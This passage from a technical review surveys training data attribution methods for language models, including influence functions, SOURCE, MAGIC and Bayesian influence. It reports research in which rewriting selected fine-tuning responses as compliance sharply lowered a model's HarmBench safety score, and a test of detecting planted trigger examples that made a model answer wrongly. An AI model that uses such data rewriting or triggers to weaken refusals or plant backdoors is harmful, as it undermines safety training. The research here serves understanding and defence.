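Removing influential examples has worked less reliably in fine-tuning. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by their effect on whether a model declines to answer a question with no known answer, in four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They took 2.5 per cent of the fine-tuning data from each end of the ranking.

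One of the highest-scoring examples asked for the social security number of Alice from *Alice in Wonderland*, and the response declined to give one. One of the lowest-scoring examples asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the response gave a vague comparison. According to the scores, giving more weight to examples like the first should make the model decline more often, and giving more weight to examples like the second should make it decline less often.

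The researchers retrained the models after deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Other weights did not produce a regular pattern either.

They then left the weights unchanged and rewrote the responses, keeping the original questions. The models declined more often when the rewritten responses declined to answer, and less often when the rewritten responses answered. Both effects were larger and lasted longer than those from rewriting randomly chosen examples.

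They repeated the experiment on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, with refusal of dangerous requests as the behaviour. The table shows the model's score on HarmBench, one of several safety tests they used. Higher scores are safer. With the data unchanged, the model scored 0.841.

| Change to the selected examples | Highest influence on refusal | Lowest influence on refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
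| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewrite the response as a refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite the response as compliance | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

The first row contradicts the influence scores. The model's score fell when the examples that were predicted to make it safer got more weight, and rose when those predicted to make it less safe did. The differences are small, though, and may be noise.

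Rewriting responses as compliance had a much larger effect, especially when the rewritten examples were the highest-scoring ones. On another set of harmful requests, however, rewriting random examples did almost as much damage (0.346) as rewriting the highest-scoring ones (0.334). Rewriting the highest-scoring examples as refusals made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

Luo and colleagues point out that rewriting a response does not test the influence formula, because the new response has a different gradient. The scores helped find questions where a different response would change the model's behaviour, but they did not reliably predict the effect of giving the original responses more or less weight.

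One likely explanation is that the remaining data makes up for what is deleted. A model can learn to decline unanswerable questions from many examples, or may already have learned it in pretraining, so deleting 2.5 per cent of the fine-tuning data changes little. Rewriting a response teaches the model something different, which can have an effect even when the other examples remain. Dai and colleagues saw clear effects from removing about the same share of the data, but their models had to learn grammar from scratch.

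Deleting documents did have an effect in Paulo and colleagues' experiments on bad advice, perhaps because removing a fifth of a small dataset left the model fewer other documents from which to learn the same behaviour.

### Pooling scores by topic

If individual documents' scores are noisy, averaging them over many similar documents should give a more stable result. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) did this for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*. They sorted 5.7 million documents from its training data into 576 categories, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats. They scored each document with TrackStar and averaged the scores in each category.

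Most categories contained 10,000 documents, so averaging the scores within a category makes their errors about 100 times smaller if those errors are independent. Averaging does not reduce errors that the documents in a category share, such as those caused by a typical length or a repeated page layout.

They compared four benchmarks. SocialIQA contains questions about people's feelings and motives, and ARC-Challenge contains school science questions. The other two are the social science and the science and engineering sections of MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Literature and social life were among the topics with a positive influence on SocialIQA. The most influential format was customer support for SocialIQA and technical documentation for the other three benchmarks. The pattern of scores for SocialIQA correlated at most 0.22 with that of any other benchmark, whereas the other three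 had correlations of 0.53 or more with one another.

The most influential category for SocialIQA was customer-support text about literature, at 16 standard deviations above the average. The same category was far below average for both MMLU benchmarks. Customer support for books is not an obvious source of social understanding, and such extreme values in both directions may mean that the documents are unusual in a way that has little to do with the subject of the questions.

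Matlin and colleagues checked the scores with unlearning, training a finished model to forget chosen documents. For each topic, they made the model forget either its most influential documents or random documents from the same topic, and compared the loss of accuracy. For SocialIQA, forgetting the influential documents reduced accuracy clearly more. The evidence for a difference was weak for science and engineering, and there was no significant difference for social science. For ARC-Challenge, forgetting the influential documents typically reduced accuracy slightly less than forgetting random ones.

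*How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), by OLMo's developer, Ai2, reports only the favourable result for literature and SocialIQA. Unlearning clearly succeeded on only one of the four benchmarks, so it supports the scores for social reasoning but not the method in general.

Unlearning is also a weaker test than retraining because, like the one-step test for facts, it briefly adjusts a finished model, which is the kind of change that gradients predict best. A model trained from the start without those documents might have learned the skill from other documents.

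In August 2026, Matlin's team added results for two more open models trained on different collections of text. They report that unlearning again had a selective effect in both, but that which categories were influential depended on the model and its data. Literature may therefore be important for one model's social reasoning but not for another's.

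## What kinds of learning can the method not see?

Iterative solvers such as ASTRA can make the inverse-curvature calculation nearly exact, but even an exact result would only describe how a finished model responds to a small change in the weight of one example. It would miss learning that depends on large parameter changes, on parameters left out of the calculation, on the order of the data or on combinations of documents. Researchers have proposed ways to account for most of these, but they usually require much more computation.

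### Weights that only work together

Influence functions treat the network's outputs as linear in its parameters, so they cannot represent abilities that appear only when several weight matrices change together. One example is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "Zorald Pfaff" and "Zorald" comes up again, the head finds the earlier occurrence and makes "Pfaff" more likely. It relies on a second head, in an earlier layer, that labels each token with the one before it, and neither head is much use without the other.

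A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, is enough to show the problem. Its output is $ab$, the target is 1 and the loss is $\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$. The derivative of the loss with respect to $a$ is $-b(1-ab)$, so $a$ barely moves while $b$ is near zero, and vice versa. The table shows gradient descent from $a = b = 0.01$ with a learning rate of 0.1. The last column shows the same training applied to a linear approximation made at the start of training.

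| Training steps | Actual output | Output of the linear approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 24 | 0.0096 | 0.0006 |
| 48 | 0.51 | 0.0011 |
| 70 | 0.99 | 0.0015 |

Influence functions make their linear approximation at the end of training, when both weights are close to 1. At that point the output looks like the sum of two separate contributions, and a document can score highly for strengthening either weight. The scores do not show that the weights had to grow together, or which documents started the growth. But small early differences have large effects in this example. Starting both weights 1 per cent higher raises the output at step 48 by about 0.005, which is 50 times the initial output.

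Grosse and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their estimates might miss the formation of circuits such as induction heads. Their calculation could not have traced these heads anyway, because it treated all the attention weights as fixed.

### Attention weights and fine-tuning

Adding the attention weights is straightforward, since most of them belong to ordinary linear layers. In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, Bao and colleagues (2025) measured the difference this makes in a very small transformer they trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They scored 500 training samples for each of ten test samples. They computed reference scores with conjugate gradient, an iterative solver that makes no Kronecker approximation. The table gives the rank correlation with the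 reference scores.

| Method | Rank correlation | Set-up time | Time per test sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, MLP and attention weights | 0.612 | 1.17 hours | 3.6 seconds |
| EK-FAC, MLP weights only | 0.523 | 1.14 hours | 2.6 seconds |
| LiSSA | 0.518 | None | 1.25 hours |
| Dot products between gradients | 0.219 | None | 5.8 seconds |
| Conjugate gradient (reference) | – | None | 15 minutes |

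These figures measure agreement with another influence calculation, not with retraining, and that calculation shares the limitations of the methods it is used to evaluate. The correlation falls from 0.612 to 0.523, a relative fall of 14.5 per cent. Bao and colleagues wrongly describe this as the share of total influence contributed by attention weights, which make up 25 per cent of the parameters they analysed. Their model, with 1.6 million analysed parameters and two attention heads, is also too small to show what the 2023 calculation missed in a model with 52 billion parameters.

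Their main contribution concerns fine-tuning. The 2023 study had to score an assistant's answers with pretrained research models, because the ordinary formula has no way to pass influence from one stage of training to the next. Bao and colleagues connect the two stages by assuming that fine-tuning minimizes its own loss $L_{\text{ft}}$ plus a penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters, $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{pt}}\rVert^2$. A small shift $\delta$ in the pretrained parameters then moves the fine-tuned ones by $\alpha(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}\delta$. Since the ordinary influence formula gives the shift that a pretraining document causes, the combined score, apart from the constant $\alpha$, is

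$$-\nabla f(\theta_{\text{ft}})^{\top}\,(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}\,H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{pt}}(z_m,\theta_{\text{pt}}).$$

EK-FAC approximates both curvature matrices. In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature $c$, a fraction $\alpha/(c+\alpha)$ of the pretraining effect remains. If $\alpha$ is 0.0001, half remains at a curvature of 0.0001 and about 1 per cent at 0.01.

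Real fine-tuning includes no such penalty. To justify assuming one, Bao and colleagues compared two open models with their fine-tuned versions and found that the parameters had moved by at most 8 per cent of their original length. They then tested whether the method could find the sentences that state a fact, using a fine-tuned model with 560 million parameters. It did better than the single-stage formula, BM25 and the other baselines when there was little damping, but was far from reliable. With a damping of 0.0001, it was hardly better than dot products.

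In one example, a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters wrongly answered that fortune cookies originated in China. The most influential Wikipedia article said that fortune cookies are not a Chinese tradition and that a very similar cookie existed in Kyoto in the 19th century. The article is clearly relevant, but it contradicts the answer it supposedly made more likely.

### Following the training run in segments

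Both formulas assume that each stage of training reached a minimum. They also don't account for when the model saw a document, although a text from the last day of training may have affected the model much more than one from the first. Unrolled differentiation removes both limitations by tracing an example's effect through every later training step.

A gradient descent step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies any earlier disturbance in the parameters by $I-\eta H$, where $H$ is the curvature at that step. With a learning rate of 0.1, 0.5 per cent of a disturbance remains after 50 steps if the curvature is 1, and 99.5 per cent remains if it is 0.001. The effects of early training therefore fade quickly in high-curvature directions and persist in low-curvature ones.

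Exact unrolling traditionally required saving the parameters at every step. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, knew of no earlier use on a model with more than 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. If a segment has $K$ steps, an example's effect at the end of it, in a direction of curvature $\sigma$, is its average gradient times

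$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}.$$

Each later segment multiplies this effect by its own $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$, which accounts for forgetting. If $\eta K=10$ in a fine-tuning stage, the effect of a pretraining document shrinks to 0.005 per cent of its size where the curvature $\sigma$ is 1, but only to 90 per cent where it is 0.01.

With a single segment, SOURCE is nearly the same as an ordinary influence function with damping $\lambda=1/(\eta K)$. For $\eta K=10$ and a curvature of 1, SOURCE multiplies the gradient by 1.00 and the influence function multiplies it by 0.91. At a curvature of 0.001, the factors are 9.95 and 9.90. Wang and colleagues used roughly this value of $\lambda$ in most of their experiments.

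SOURCE uses EK-FAC to calculate these expressions. With six saved versions of the model, it takes about six times as much computation as EK-FAC influence functions. The paper also describes a variant that averages the parameters within each of three segments, which reduces the factor to three. The first open-source implementation of SOURCE appeared in 2026 in the Bergson library by Quirke and colleagues.

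In tests on models of up to 120 million parameters, SOURCE generally had a higher linear datamodeling score (LDS) than the other methods. Its advantage was clearest in networks trained for only three passes over noisy data and those trained on one dataset and then another. In the networks trained on noisy data, EK-FAC influence functions did worse than TracIn, which uses no curvature matrix.

The comparison in the SOURCE paper probably understates what EK-FAC can do. It set EK-FAC's damping to only 0.00000001, while SOURCE has suitable damping built in. Part of SOURCE's advantage over EK-FAC may come from better damping, which an ordinary influence function could also use.

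### Differentiating through the whole run

SOURCE still averages over thousands of steps. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) treats the whole training run as one function that takes the weights of the training examples and returns the query measurement. It then calculates this function's exact derivative, the metagradient.

The calculation starts with the query gradient at the final parameters and works backwards through training. At each step, it computes how the weight of every example in the batch affected the query through that update, then how the query depends on the parameters and optimizer state before the update. Adding up the contributions from all the steps gives the exact influence of every example. The algorithm saves only a few states and recomputes the rest, which takes $T+T\log T$ training steps for a run of $T$ steps.

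When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1 per cent of the training data, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 on an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the existing methods, including EK-FAC, did no better than guessing. Every retraining run began from the same parameters and kept the same data order. This removes noise that would limit any method's score, but it also means the methods must predict the result of one particular run, which EK-FAC was not designed to do. That may explain part of the gap.

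In practice, each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. This is feasible for one question about a small model, and Ilyas and Engstrom found MAGIC faster than EK-FAC for a single query. But MAGIC's total computation grows in proportion to the number of queries, while EK-FAC's stays roughly constant. Tracing 100 queries through the pretraining of a large model with MAGIC would take as much computation as 300 to 500 pretraining runs.

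MAGIC also needs a training procedure whose result changes smoothly with the weights of the data, and many standard procedures lack this property. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the resulting model as the starting point. The method then cannot attribute anything to the data used in those steps, which may be when circuits begin to form.

### Errors in methods that follow training

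Attribution methods that follow the training run introduce errors of their own. Deng, Hu and colleagues measured these errors in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (May 2026). They removed one example from a single training step, replayed the rest of the run and compared the actual change in loss with the predicted change.

The largest correctable error came from the optimizer. The formulas Deng and colleagues examined assume plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with AdamW, which keeps running averages of the gradient and its square and adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. They derived a formula that follows AdamW's updates. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and measured changes.

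| Model and training data | Learning rate | Plain gradient descent formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
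| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Most of the remaining error came from the first-order approximation. Each training step adds a small error that grows with the learning rate, and these errors accumulate until the end of the run, so predictions were worst for examples from early in training. Pretraining has far more steps than these experiments, so its earliest documents would probably be the hardest to trace.

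Deng and colleagues also derived a measure of this error that needs no retraining. Its rank correlation with the actual error was between 0.83 and 0.89, so a user could at least tell which scores to distrust.

### Differences between training runs

Two models trained on the same data differ because their starting parameters and the order of their batches are random. Ilyas and Engstrom hold this randomness fixed. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) instead treat each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models, and ask how removing a given example would change that distribution.

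The usual measure of influence is the change in a model's average behaviour across training runs, which can hide a large effect. Suppose that models trained with a certain document always give an answer a probability of 0.5. Without the document, half of them give it 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The average is the same, so the measured influence is zero, even though removing the document makes the model's behaviour much less predictable. In a small curve-fitting experiment, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one training point shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs.

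This view also changes what a failed leave-one-out test means. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out retraining is noisy rather than fundamentally incompatible with influence functions. Suppose that removing one document changes the average log-probability of an answer by 0.001, while the log-probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. Measuring the change to within half its size, at 95 per cent confidence, would take about 300,000 runs with the document and as many without it. For a group of documents whose combined effect is 0.1, it would take about 30 runs with the group and 30 without it.

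The tests of SOURCE fit this explanation, since every method's LDS dropped sharply when only one example was removed. But a noisy test cannot confirm the estimates either, so it does not show whether the scores for individual documents in the 2023 rankings were right.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also proved that the result of unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function, except for a component in directions of zero curvature, if the learning rate falls at a suitable pace and the parameters settle at a local minimum. The proof allows more than one minimum but requires that the example's gradient have no component in those flat directions. On a small regression task, the correlation between the two methods rose to about 0.9 late in training.

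The order of the data should therefore matter less the closer a model is to convergence. Training for large language models usually stops well before convergence, so the theorem gives only limited support for using the formula on them.

### Why scores may not add up

Influence scores are usually most useful for groups of training examples, such as when deciding which documents to filter out. The standard approach is to add up the scores of the group's members, and the LDS uses the same sum for its predictions. This sum can be smaller or larger than the group's actual influence.

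Adding up the influences of individual documents underestimates their combined effect when the documents duplicate one another. Suppose a model gives a fact a probability of 0.9 after training on two articles that state it, 0.85 after training on either one alone, and 0.1 after training on neither. Removing either article alone lowers the probability by 0.05, so the individual effects add up to 0.1, but removing both articles lowers it by 0.8.

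The opposite error occurs when the output is the product of two weights, $ab$. Suppose one set of documents raised $a$ from 0.01 to 1 and another did the same for $b$. Undoing either change alone lowers the output by 0.99, so adding the two effects predicts a fall of 1.98. Undoing both actually lowers it by just under 1. The sum is too large because the output depends on both weights, so each set is credited with nearly all of it.

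More exact derivatives do not solve this problem. MAGIC's derivative is exact, and its predictions were nearly perfect when 1 per cent of the data was missing, but they got worse as the share rose to 20 per cent. As *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains, one metagradient gives a prediction for every subset of the data. All these predictions come from the same linear approximation around the full dataset. Ilyas and Engstrom note that no method that adds up individual scores can predict well when training responds erratically to small changes in the data.

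The most direct safeguard is to remove the chosen group and retrain. Unlike the LDS, this tests the top of the ranking directly. In the SOURCE paper, Bae and colleagues took 100 test examples that a classifier had got right and, for each one, removed top-ranked training examples and retrained until the classifier got it wrong. On all four tasks, SOURCE was better than EK-FAC at finding the decisive training examples.

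### Which question the scores answer

Two methods can also disagree because they estimate different things. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, published in September 2026, point out that every influence score depends on three choices: the behaviour to measure, the change to make to the training example, and the way the model would respond to that change. (Three of them had also written the 2024 study that questioned whether influence functions work on language models.)

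The first experiment used a clothing-image classifier simple enough to calculate each effect almost exactly. The ranking of training examples changed depending on whether an example was removed or given more weight, and on whether the effect was measured on the loss or on the score of the correct class. The ranking from letting the model settle at a new minimum, which is what the inverse Hessian represents, was almost unrelated to the ranking from a single training step. So if an influence function and a plain gradient comparison disagree, that alone is not evidence that either is inaccurate.

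For language models, the choice of which behaviour to measure greatly affected which training examples were found. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions, some with wrong answers and others with explanations that did not fit, then ranked the training examples by their influence on several measures. Measures based on the answer token were good at finding the wrong answers but poor at finding the bad explanations, while the loss on the explanation did the reverse.

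In another test, some training examples taught the model to answer wrongly when a trigger appeared in a certain context. The table shows how well TracIn found these examples. The first column is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and was about 0.1 for a random one.

| Measured behaviour | Area under the curve | Correct among the top 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
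| Loss on the explanation | 0.104 | 12% |
| Loss on the whole response | 0.481 | 57% |
| Score of the answer token | 0.872 | 95% |

When Li and colleagues removed the top tenth of examples ranked by the answer token and retrained the model, the trigger's success rate fell from 80.9 per cent to about 5 per cent.

They did not test EK-FAC, but its scores also use a query gradient. The 2023 rankings might therefore have had different texts at the top if the scores had been based on a narrower measure than the log-probability of a whole answer.

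### Sampling instead of inverting

Kreer, Wu and colleagues avoid inverting the curvature matrix altogether in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They start from the trained model and take many small training steps with random noise added, which produces a cloud of nearby models that fit the data about equally well. A penalty on distance from the original parameters keeps the cloud from drifting away. For each sampled model, they record the loss on every training example and the value of the query. The influence is then

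$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m)=-\operatorname{Cov}\big(L(z_m,\theta),\,f(\theta)\big),$$

where the covariance is taken over the sampled models. If models that fit a document well also tend to give the query's answer a high probability, the document has a positive score.

To first order, this equals the damped influence function, but it also depends on the shape of the loss further from the trained parameters. For example, if a model has one parameter and a total training loss of $100\theta^4$, the curvature at the minimum is zero, so the classical formula is undefined without damping. But the loss rises steeply a little further out, so the covariance is finite even without the penalty, and parameters sampled in proportion to $e^{-100\theta^4}$ have a standard deviation of about 0.18.

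The method also works for any kind of layer and gives scores for pairs of individual tokens. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, it linked "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three".

On CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian method and EK-FAC had similar LDS results, with EK-FAC slightly ahead when there was more data and slightly behind when there was less. EK-FAC was about five times faster. In a fine-tuning test on a language model with 14 million parameters, the Bayesian method was less accurate, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling from language models. They had no retraining results for larger models.

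In a speed test on language models of up to billions of parameters, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC at the largest sizes. But the test used only 18 queries and 400 training sequences, too few to make EK-FAC's long set-up worthwhile. The Bayesian method needs a forward pass over every candidate sequence for each sampled model, and the test used 2,000 sampled models. With that many, searching 10 million sequences would take several hundred times as much computation as calculating one gradient per sequence.

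The sampler's settings, such as the penalty strength and the amount of noise, also help define what the scores mean, and there is no established way to choose them. In their conference slides, Kreer and colleagues list this as an open problem and put the method's current scale at about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens. The 2023 search covered 100 times as much text.
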